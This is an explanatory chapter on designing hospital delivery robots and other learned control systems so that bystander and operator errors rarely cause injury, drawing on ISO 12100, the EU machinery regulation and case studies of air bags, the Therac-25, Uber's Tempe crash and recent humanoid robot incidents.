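# Designing for bystander and operator error in learned control systems

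## The people around an automated machine

A hospital delivery robot carries medicines, samples and linen along corridors it shares with patients, visitors and staff. A trained neural network controls some or all of its movements, whereas earlier machines followed rules written by engineers. Designing for bystander and operator error means building such machines so that injuries stay rare and slight, even though some people nearby know nothing about them and operators sometimes make mistakes. Most of the methods come from machine safety, an engineering discipline developed for factories, where workers were trained and machines were often fenced off.

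One hypothetical example is a robot with wheels and one arm. It has a top speed of 1.2 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, and an effective mass (the mass that takes part in a collision) of 60 kg. A learned controller turns its sensor readings into commands to the motors and brakes. One remote operator watches eight of these robots.

Moxi, a one-armed hospital delivery robot from the Texan company Diligent Robotics, weighs 300 pounds (136 kg), according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*. The company began rolling out a second version in August 2026, after five years of work in more than 25 hospitals, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Diligent Begins Rolling Out Moxi 2.0 Delivery Robot for Hospitals*. Diligent Robotics designed that version for hospitals with 15 or more robots, and a hospital with that many is unlikely to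 pay for one operator per robot.

### How the robot arrives at a movement

The robot runs in what engineers call a sense-decide-act loop. Cameras and a laser scanner measure the corridor, the controller computes a command from the measurements, and the actuators (the parts that move or apply force) carry it out. Then the sensors measure again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots with learned components, stress that the loop is closed, meaning that each action changes the surroundings and therefore the observations used to choose the next action. For example, a visitor who steps aside for the robot appears in a new place in the next camera image. The loop also takes time. If a quarter of a second passes between a camera image and the braking it triggers, a robot at top speed travels 30 cm before it starts to brake.

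An engineer can write the middle part of the loop by hand. For example, a rule might tell the robot to slow to 0.3 m/s when the scanner detects anything within a metre and stop at 40 cm. This may be a bad rule, because a foot can stick out below the scan height, but a reviewer can read it, find the gap, and work out what the robot will do at 39 cm.

A learned controller's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program has adjusted, so there is no such line to read. In imitation learning, people perform the task while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. The program then adjusts the parameters until the network's commands are close to the recorded ones. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* describes a small version of this with Moxi, in which a person moves the arm through an unfamiliar task while saying things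 like "start here" and "grab this". Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The robot tries movements, usually in simulation, a formula awards points for the results, and the program adjusts the parameters to favour movements that earned more points.

Suppose no demonstration contained a visitor crouching to tie a shoe, or the formula had no term for brushing past someone. The network will still output a command when it meets that visitor, and nobody ever settled what the command should be. (Distribution shift is the name for such a difference between the situations in training and those in use.)

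A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "take this to the nurses' station", and outputs robot movements. It lets developers transfer knowledge from pictures and text to the robot, so they do not have to teach it every object and phrase from scratch.

The textbook chapter *Safety* concludes from this that engineers should treat a trained model as an unreliable component, because it has no meaningful functional specification, and ask what the whole machine does when that component is wrong. The premise needs qualifying, since anyone can write "do not strike people" and test a network against it. But nobody can write the correct command for every possible camera image, so a reviewer cannot check the network the way one checks the 40 cm rule.

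The network also changes over time. Gao and colleagues point out that new observations during a delivery change the robot's next action but not the network's parameters, which change when engineers retrain it on recorded experience. Diligent wants to retrain its network often. The Robot Report describes upgraded sensors on the new Moxi that collect richer data to speed up the company's learning. Hospital staff who are used to one controller may therefore find a different one in the same robot after an update.

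### Who is in the corridor

A bystander is a person within reach of the machine who neither runs it nor has had training for it. An operator commands, supervises or assists it, on the spot or from elsewhere. Maintenance workers repair and adjust it, and they need separate treatment because they put their hands inside. For the hospital robot the differences look roughly like this:

| | Bystander: a visitor | Operator: the person watching eight robots | Maintenance worker: a technician with the covers off |
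|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | In the robot's tasks and the control screen | In its mechanical and electrical parts |
| Consent | None; came to see a relative | Took the job | Took the job, with its known dangers |
| Protective equipment | None | Needs none at a desk | Gloves, safety shoes, a lock on the power switch |
| Knowledge of the machine | Whatever a glance gives | Its usual behaviour, through cameras | Its parts, though perhaps not its network |
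| Ability to stop it | A red button, if they find it and know what it does | A stop command over the network | Cuts the power |

Operator and bystander are roles, and people move between them. A nurse is an operator while she is sending the robot to the pharmacy. An agency nurse on her first night who hasn't been told about the robot is a bystander, even though she is also a nurse.

The law groups these people differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the machinery law that applies from 20 January 2027, uses "operator" for anyone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, so the technician counts as one. It uses "supervisor" for the person responsible for overseeing autonomous mobile machinery, and "exposed person" for anyone wholly or partly in the danger zone, trained or not. Unlike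 a worker at a factory press, who may lose a finger through their own error, a remote operator is never in the danger zone and can injure only other people.

Bystanders also differ from one another. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine design, lists three groups besides users that designers should consider. People who run neighbouring machines probably know the specific hazards. Office staff know little about those hazards but know the site's safety rules and authorised routes. Visitors and members of the public, including children, probably know very little about either. Hospitals also have patients who have just woken from an anaesthetic. Such patients are in the corridors every day and are slower than visitors to notice a robot and get out of its way.

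(The draft is a guide to current thinking and has no force yet. ISO's members voted it down at the end of 2025, and a third version went out for comment in August 2026, according to the consultancy page IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*. The 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces, has the same definitions of harm, hazard and risk.)

### One wrong turn

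A visitor stands outside a patient's room, reading the number on the door, as a robot approaches from behind at 1.2 m/s. Two porters are pushing a bed the other way. The controller steers the robot right to avoid the bed, and the robot runs into the visitor.

The harm is the visitor's injury, such as a bruised hip or a hip broken in a fall. The crushed flowers do not count because ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health.

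ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which here is the robot's moving mass. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in defining it as a state of the system that leads to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. The second definition is more helpful here because a delivery robot always has a moving mass, but a designer can try to rule out the state in which it moves at full speed towards a person the controller has not detected.

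Exposure is the presence of visitors where the hazard can reach them. It is measured by how many people come there, how often they come and how long they stay. A wrong turn that could hit a visitor during the day would hit only a wall at three in the morning, when no one is there.

Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. ISO makes the likelihood depend on exposure, on the occurrence of a hazardous event (the turn), and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm, which is poor for someone with their back turned. Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Let the controller make such a turn once in 10,000 corridor trips, let someone be in the way on one trip in five, and let half of those people get clear:

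1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/100,000

If each of the eight robots makes 60 trips a day, the fleet makes 480 trips a day and has one contact about every seven months.

The multiplication is valid only if wrong turns and people coincide by chance, which is hard to believe for a learned controller. The network computes the turn from an image that includes the visitor, the flowers and the bed, so it may be more likely to go wrong in a busy corridor. If somebody is in the way at half of all wrong turns instead of a fifth, the interval falls to under three months. Nobody will know these fractions accurately before the robot is in use. ISO advises putting resources into reducing the risk rather than into estimating it with perfect precision.

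The robot could have a second scanner, separate from the learned controller, that stops the wheels whenever something comes within half a metre. This protective stop is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure immediately raises the risk. If the scanner breaks, the robot may keep delivering and nobody may notice for a while, but the visitor is already at greater risk. The touchscreen on which nurses enter orders is not a safety function, since its failure only prevents a delivery.

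### Design first, warnings last

ISO's three-step method sets a fixed order for dealing with such a risk, and the EU regulation requires manufacturers to follow the same order.

The designer first removes or reduces the hazard through the design itself. ISO's examples include limiting the mass or speed of moving parts, which limits their kinetic energy. At top speed, the hospital robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 60 × 1.2², or about 43 joules. At 0.6 m/s it has about 11 joules, a quarter as much. If the gearing prevents higher speeds on a level floor, the robot's energy there can't exceed this lower figure, whatever the network outputs. Rounded edges and arm joints with no gap that could trap a finger also reduce hazards by design.

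Safeguards come second and address the hazards that the design could not remove. A factory would put up a fence, but a hospital corridor cannot have one, so the robot gets devices that detect people, such as the second scanner and a bumper that cuts the drive on contact. An emergency stop button also helps, but the EU regulation allows it only as a backup to other safeguards.

Warnings, instructions and training come last, after built-in measures and safeguards, and address whatever risk is left. ISO uses this order because measures built into the machine are likely to keep working, while even a well-designed safeguard can fail or people can defeat it, and instructions "may not be followed". The draft also forbids designers to substitute training or experience for built-in measures or safeguards wherever those are practicable.

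Training the network better does not count as part of the first step. If engineers add a thousand demonstrations with visitors in doorways and wrong turns become ten times rarer, the risk falls, but each remaining wrong turn still involves the same 60 kg moving at the same speed. *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a pressure tank for flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from getting that high, even with thinner walls. Retraining is like thickening the walls, at least in that it does not make a failure less harmful, while a speed limit outside the network is like the valve.

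The last step hardly reaches the visitor. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must inform "users" of the remaining risks, and the user here is the hospital. The hospital can put up a poster at the entrance or mark a lane on the floor, but visitors on their way to a sick relative may not read the poster or know its language. Training isn't feasible for someone who will be in the building for an hour. Lights and sounds work better because they come from the robot itself. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’*, a report from a Delaware hospital, shows how important they may be: Moxi moves quietly and, in one employee's experience, sometimes arrives unannounced. Still, a visitor who hears a beep learns only that something is near, not that the robot is about to turn right. A person with a walking frame may understand the warning and be unable to act on it.

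Bystanders have had no instruction, so nearly all their protection has to come from the design and the safeguards. The designer has to ask what the machine can do to them.

The operator does get instructions but can still make mistakes. Dobbe lists four things that anyone or anything in control of a process needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of how the process behaves. The remote operator has a goal and a way to act, but limited ability to observe. An operator who divides attention evenly among eight robots watches each one for seven and a half seconds a minute, and a robot at top speed travels 63 metres in the rest of that minute. The operator's model is even more limited, because the operator has to predict the behaviour of a network whose rules nobody wrote.

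According to ISO's draft, designers should expect lapses of concentration, shortcuts, and pressure to keep the machine running. Some of this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. Dobbe reports Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings, so reducing it means changing those surroundings. Suppose the operator restarts robot 5 while looking at the picture from robot 6, and a visitor is leaning on robot 5. More training might make this error rarer, but the EU regulation is stricter. It requires a control system in which reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations, and a screen that lets someone mix up two robots is part of the manufacturer's design.

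## Three controllers whose specifications left people out

Accident reports show which people and actions earlier designers overlooked, so a designer should read them before writing requirements for the hospital robot. This section examines three cases in detail, involving front air bags in American cars of the 1990s, the Therac-25 radiation machine, and a self-driving test car that Uber ran in Arizona. In each case a controller hurt people its specification had left out. A specification states what a controller must do, for whom and under what conditions. Engineers wrote the air bag and Therac-25 controllers by hand. The test car is closer to the hospital robot because it combined handwritten rules with software that had to recognise what the sensors picked up.

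### Air bags sized for an average man

A front air bag has a simple controller. A sensor measures how sharply the car is slowing down, and when the reading passes a threshold, a control unit fires an inflator that fills the bag in about a twentieth of a second. In the designs of the early 1990s, no sensor detected who was sitting in front of the bag.

The specification for these airbags was a crash test. A safety standard enforced by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, required carmakers to run a car into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph (48 km/h), with dummies the size of an average man, about 175 cm tall and 78 kg, in the front seats. The loads on the dummies had to stay under set limits whether or not they wore belts. The unbelted test made sense when the government settled the rule in 1984, because only about one American in seven wore a belt.

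In a crash at that speed, an unbelted 78 kg man keeps moving at 13.4 m/s after the car has stopped, with about 7,000 joules of kinetic energy. The airbag has to be full before he reaches it and absorb much of that energy over a few tens of centimetres. Carmakers met the requirement with powerful inflators. But the bag expands at 200 km/h or more, and it can break the neck of someone who is already touching the cover when it bursts out.

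Many people sat that close. Short drivers moved the seat forward to reach the pedals. Babies in rear-facing seats had their heads a few centimetres from the dashboard, and children without belts slid forward when the driver braked just before the crash. Many of the fatal crashes happened at low speed and would otherwise have caused only minor injuries.

NHTSA investigated these deaths individually, and by April 2000 it had confirmed that inflating air bags had killed 158 people: 92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers. This count includes only investigated cases, so it may miss some deaths. NHTSA also made a statistical estimate that air bags had saved more than 5,000 lives. Air bags clearly saved more people than they killed, but most of those saved were adults, while most of those killed were children.

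The fixes began with warnings, which come last in ISO's order. In November 1996 NHTSA required bolder warning labels and urged parents to put children in the back. In March 1997 it let carmakers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a milder test, and carmakers fitted weaker inflators to most cars of the 1998 model year. A more thorough rule followed in May 2000, which carmakers had to phase in from September 2003. It added test dummies of a small woman and of children aged one, three and six. To protect the children, a carmaker could keep the bag switched off or make it inflate gently enough not to injure them. The rule also lowered the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 mph (40 km/h), which cut the kinetic energy of the unbelted male dummy by almost a third.

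To keep the airbag off for a child, the controller must measure something the old loop did not, usually the weight on the seat. This creates a new kind of failure, because the controller may classify a small adult as a child and leave the airbag off in a serious crash.

### The Therac-25 and the fast typist

The Therac-25 treated tumours with an electron beam, or with X-rays for deeper tumours. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. To make X-rays, the machine fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so the patient's safety depended on the beam and the turntable being set for the same mode.

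The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which blocked the beam when something was wrong. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer wrote that software over several years, building on code begun in 1972 for an older machine. The software seems to have had little written specification. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, complained in 1986 that AECL apparently had no documentation of the software's specifications or test plan for it.

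AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the assumption that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either figure.

The designers had not planned for an operator who corrected a typing mistake quickly. On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, a shortcut AECL had added after operators complained that data entry took too long. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

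Several routines in the program ran at the same time and shared some memory. The set-up routine read the mode and energy and set the beam to match, including the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. Another routine read the same entry and moved the turntable. Once the operator had reached the bottom of the form, the program could treat the entry as complete, and the set-up routine did not read it again. If she went back and changed "x" to "e" within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the program apparently never checked whether the two matched. A slower typist would not have triggered this error, which is called a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

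The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side listed this as a "dose input 2" error, and the manual gave no further explanation. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose that was too high or too low. The display showed 6 of 202 units delivered, and the machine treated the fault as a low-priority pause. It often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because someone had unplugged the video monitor and the audio monitor was broken.

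Later simulations put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads; he had been prescribed 180. He died from the overdose five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died on 1 May.

The operator typed a wrong letter and chose to resume after an unexplained pause. Both were ordinary mistakes that a designer could have expected. The error message gave her no reason to think the pause was dangerous, and the display suggested that the patient had received too small a dose.

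Neither AECL's testing nor two years of use at Tyler, on more than 500 patients, had revealed the fault. After the first accident there, AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day without reproducing the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the cause after the second accident by going through the steps with the operator and practising until he could type them fast enough to trigger the fault. AECL's quality assurance manager had told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Hours of use cover only the sequences that operators happen to enter and the speeds at which they type.

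AECL also gave hospitals reasons not to investigate. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, the company wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused it. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff believed this because AECL had said that earlier modifications improved the hazard rate at least 100,000-fold. Hospitals bought eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

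The most useful evidence on the cause comes from the Therac-20, which had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, then ran without trouble for months. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. The Therac-20's separate circuits kept the beam off, so the error injured nobody. The two machines differed in other ways, but the comparison supports Leveson and Turner's view that AECL's basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that depended on software for its safety.

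The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. AECL's plan for correcting it went through five revisions, the last in July 1987, and the design changes included hardware safeguards against software errors. Meanwhile, a second patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987, nine months after Hager found the fault at Tyler.

Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use. The hospital robot's bumper, for example, is an independent safeguard only if its signal can cut the drive without passing through the computer that runs the network.

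### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

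She crossed where there was no crosswalk and where signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross. But the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away, and bricks on the median formed what looked like a path. On one day in June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on this stretch, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such people, but the software had no provision for them.

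The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the software worked. The software used data from a lidar (a laser scanner), radars and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). If that path crossed the car's, the car slowed down or steered away.

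When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The software assigned no goal to an object in the class "other" and treated it as standing still. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the car did |
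|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
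| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s takes about three seconds to cross one of that road's 4.1 m lanes. Two positions measured half a second apart would differ by 70 cm, enough to show that something is moving sideways towards the car's lane. The software discarded the earlier positions each time it changed the object's class. A tracker that ignored the classes would probably have given a few seconds' warning.

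The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

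If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to its limits, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car therefore braked least when a crash was unavoidable and hard braking could have made it less severe.

The jerk limit would have weakened the braking even without the delay. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman at that moment. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 50 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h, and the woman would have had roughly 0.3 seconds more to get clear.

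The Volvo had its own automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

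Volvo assumed perfect sensors in that simulation, and the real car was travelling at close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could deal with pedestrians. But a track test supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the crash scenario with a moving dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

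The following table separates perception from the rules and decisions that people had written down, and shows what Uber changed.

| Part of the system | Kind | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Perception | Radar detected the woman at 5.6 seconds | |
| Classifying it | Perception | Never classified her as a pedestrian | Classified her correctly at 4.5 seconds in Uber's simulation |
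| Tracking history | Written rule | Dropped when the class changed | Kept |
| Pedestrians' goals | Written rule | No crossing goal away from crosswalks | Could include crossing anywhere |
| Emergency braking | Written rule | Delayed for one second, then used only to prevent a crash | Immediate, even if only to soften a crash |
| Volvo's braking | Design decision | Off | On |

Only the classification was a failure of perception. The classifier was presumably a trained network, since the NTSB mentions that such systems rely on machine learning. The agency considers errors of this kind normal in a system under development. Engineers could have found the other problems by reading the rules and asking what would happen to someone whose class kept changing.

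In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That software combined all the changes, including better classification, so the simulation doesn't show which of them would have saved her. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. That limit is itself a safety measure, because a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. The city also replaced the brick path with rocks and added more signs.

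### The dispute over the operator

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB found from camera footage that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but it had recorded no input in the 19 minutes before the crash.

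The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

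The human-factors consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that her inattention was a predictable product of the design. She had completed the same loop 73 times in a car that drove itself, and Uber had far more time and knowledge with which to prevent the crash. He suggests that the agency called her the probable cause because, by a convention in transport safety, the cause is whatever happened last before the accident. This is his inference, since the report doesn't define the term. (He also regards the pedestrian's decision to cross as a prime cause.)

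Much of the evidence for the objection comes from the NTSB itself, which describes the operator's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber's cars had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and with so few checks they probably missed others. Uber could therefore have foreseen the problem from its own records alone.

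The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It calculated that an operator coming out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact could have seen the pedestrian and had 1.9 seconds to brake fully. The actual margin may have been smaller. In a police test, an officer saw a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet (194 m), but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. Unlike an ordinary driver, an operator also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, and waiting one second to see what the car would do takes more than half of the 1.9 seconds.

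Green's case is weaker when he treats her behaviour as inevitable. Nobody can concentrate on the same road for 73 loops, but losing concentration is different from streaming a television show despite knowing the rule against it. It can be true both that she failed to do her job and that Uber could have expected some operators to fail. The second claim matters more to a designer, who cannot choose every operator but can decide whether a glance at a phone removes a pedestrian's last protection. Uber's arrangement was inadequate by the EU machinery regulation's standard for foreseeable human errors.

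Uber put a second person back in the car when it resumed testing. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and limited time in that seat to four hours per shift.

### What a longer specification would not have fixed

Designers could have anticipated the people these machines hurt. Children rode in front seats, operators corrected typing mistakes, and Uber trained its staff to watch for people crossing between crosswalks. But the crash test, the radiation program and the rules for predicting paths did not account for this behavior. The designer of the hospital robot can start by asking porters and night nurses who uses the corridors and what they do there. A good record can't replace asking, since the machine at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients, and Uber's fleet had driven the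 route 50,000 times, before anyone learned what the specifications had left out.

More complete specifications would have helped. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors. Still, each of the three cases had a problem that extra requirements alone would not have fixed.

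Adding a child to the air bag test would have shown that an inflator strong enough for an unbelted 78 kg man was too strong for a child against the dashboard. Resolving that conflict still required either accepting less protection for the unbelted man or finding a way to detect who was in the seat.

AECL could have specified that the beam and the turntable must always match. The same programmer would then have added a check to the same program, where routines shared memory without proper coordination, so the check might have had its own race condition. The Therac-20's separate circuits did not have that weakness.

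In Tempe, a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would have applied only to objects that Uber's software classified as pedestrians, and the software never classified the woman as one. Keeping her tracking history when the software reclassified her and leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on would have been more useful, because neither measure required the software to classify her correctly. The instructions already required the operator to watch the road and forbade her to use a phone.

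The hospital robot could fail in the same way. Its specification can require it to stop for people, including visitors, patients, children and anyone crouching to tie a shoe, but the network may still classify a crouching visitor in a dark coat as a laundry bag. The second scanner would still stop the robot, because it does not depend on that classification. But it will also stop the robot for real laundry bags, and staff tired of restarting the robot may ask the manufacturer to make the scanner less sensitive, much as Uber delayed its cars' braking to avoid unnecessary stops.

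## Listing who can be hurt and how

Fast typists and children in front seats are easy to think of after an accident. To think of such people earlier, a designer can take four steps: specify the operating conditions, list everyone who can come within the machine's reach in each phase of its use, list what those people may do, and trace how a command could hurt them. The operating conditions come first because nobody can list the people at risk without a specific place and time. A hospital porter, for example, can list the people in a third-floor corridor on a Tuesday afternoon.

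### From the floor plan to the people

The operating conditions are the places, times, speeds and people the designer has planned for. The hospital robot might work in the corridors and lifts of four ward floors, day and night, at up to 1.2 m/s, among patients, visitors and staff. Its designer might exclude the emergency department, where people run, and the basement, which has a ramp.

An exclusion is useful only if something keeps the robot out. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊, China Newsweek, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall left its set path during a show in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026 and knocked over an elderly person in the front row, and that no barrier separated the robot from the audience. The hospital robot's designer should therefore also list what could take the robot over the boundary, such as a lift that opens on the wrong floor.

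ISO 12100 asks designers to look for hazards in every relevant phase of a machine's life, as DIN, the German standards body, summarises it. For the hospital robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Phase | Who can come within reach | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and test runs | Engineers, but also patients and visitors, because the wards stay open | Assume that the robot already works; stand close to watch |
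| Deliveries by day | Visitors, children, wheelchair users, porters with beds | Step out of a doorway; block the robot to see whether it stops |
| Deliveries at night | Nurses, confused patients | Walk barefoot in dim light; hold on to the robot for support |
| Loading | Nurses, curious patients | Reach into the drawer while the arm is moving |
| Stopped with a fault | Anyone who wants to get past | Push it, lean on it, press buttons |
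| Cleaning and repair | Cleaners, technicians | Smear a sensor; leave a cover open |
| After an update | All of these people | Expect the robot to give way where the old version did |

The first row is easy to forget if a designer lists only the audiences at performances. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in China's Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She was visiting with her kindergarten class, and her family said she lost four teeth, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). An employee was controlling the robot with a remote, and a museum official said the employee had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) adds, in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), that this was a test rehearsal and that the museum had not yet opened the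 show to the public.

Some groups need a fuller description than a table entry allows. Small children change direction without looking, and their heads are at about the height of the robot's drawer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists, among similar cases, a security robot that rolled over a child in a mall in July 2016.

A wheelchair user cannot step sideways and needs about a metre and a half of free floor to turn round. The footrests stick out low in front, where a robot's scanner may miss them, and the user's hands are on the wheel rims, exposed to anything passing close by. An emergency stop button on top of the robot may be out of reach. Designers can learn much of this by asking wheelchair users. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, consulted a spinal injury charity before they analysed MammoBot, a two-armed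 robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They added comfort checks and points at which the patient can speak up.

Other people will interfere with the robot for fun. A teenager making a video may jump in front of it or hang a coat over its camera. Usually the robot stops and no one is hurt, so everyone watching comes to believe that it always stops.

People may copy an action without the conditions that made it safe. For example, a nurse familiar with the robot squeezes between it and the wall while it waits for a lift. The visitor behind her does the same a moment later, as the robot starts to turn.

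### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performed kung fu for a crowd of children at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. It kept moving forward as it punched and kicked, then turned and kicked a boy of about six, who doubled over in pain, according to Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026). His parent later said he was all right. The AI Incident Database entry identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1, mentions the lack of clear barriers, and gives no established cause.

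A person was probably operating the robot remotely. The boy's parent told the newspaper Dahe Daily that the person in charge of the park was operating it, according to the Hong Kong reporter 林 in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*. Sing Tao Headline reports that the robot stopped and backed away right after the kick, which is consistent with remote control but does not prove it. Futurism also mentions remote control, without naming a source. The main evidence is therefore the parent's statement, which the park has neither confirmed nor denied. Someone at the park hung up when Dahe Daily telephoned.

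Even if the parent is right, nobody has reported what the operator commanded. The operator may have pressed a button for that kick, or may have started a routine that contained it and then failed to stop the robot as it moved towards the children. A designer should list both possibilities. A fixed barrier beyond the robot's reach would have protected the boy in either case.

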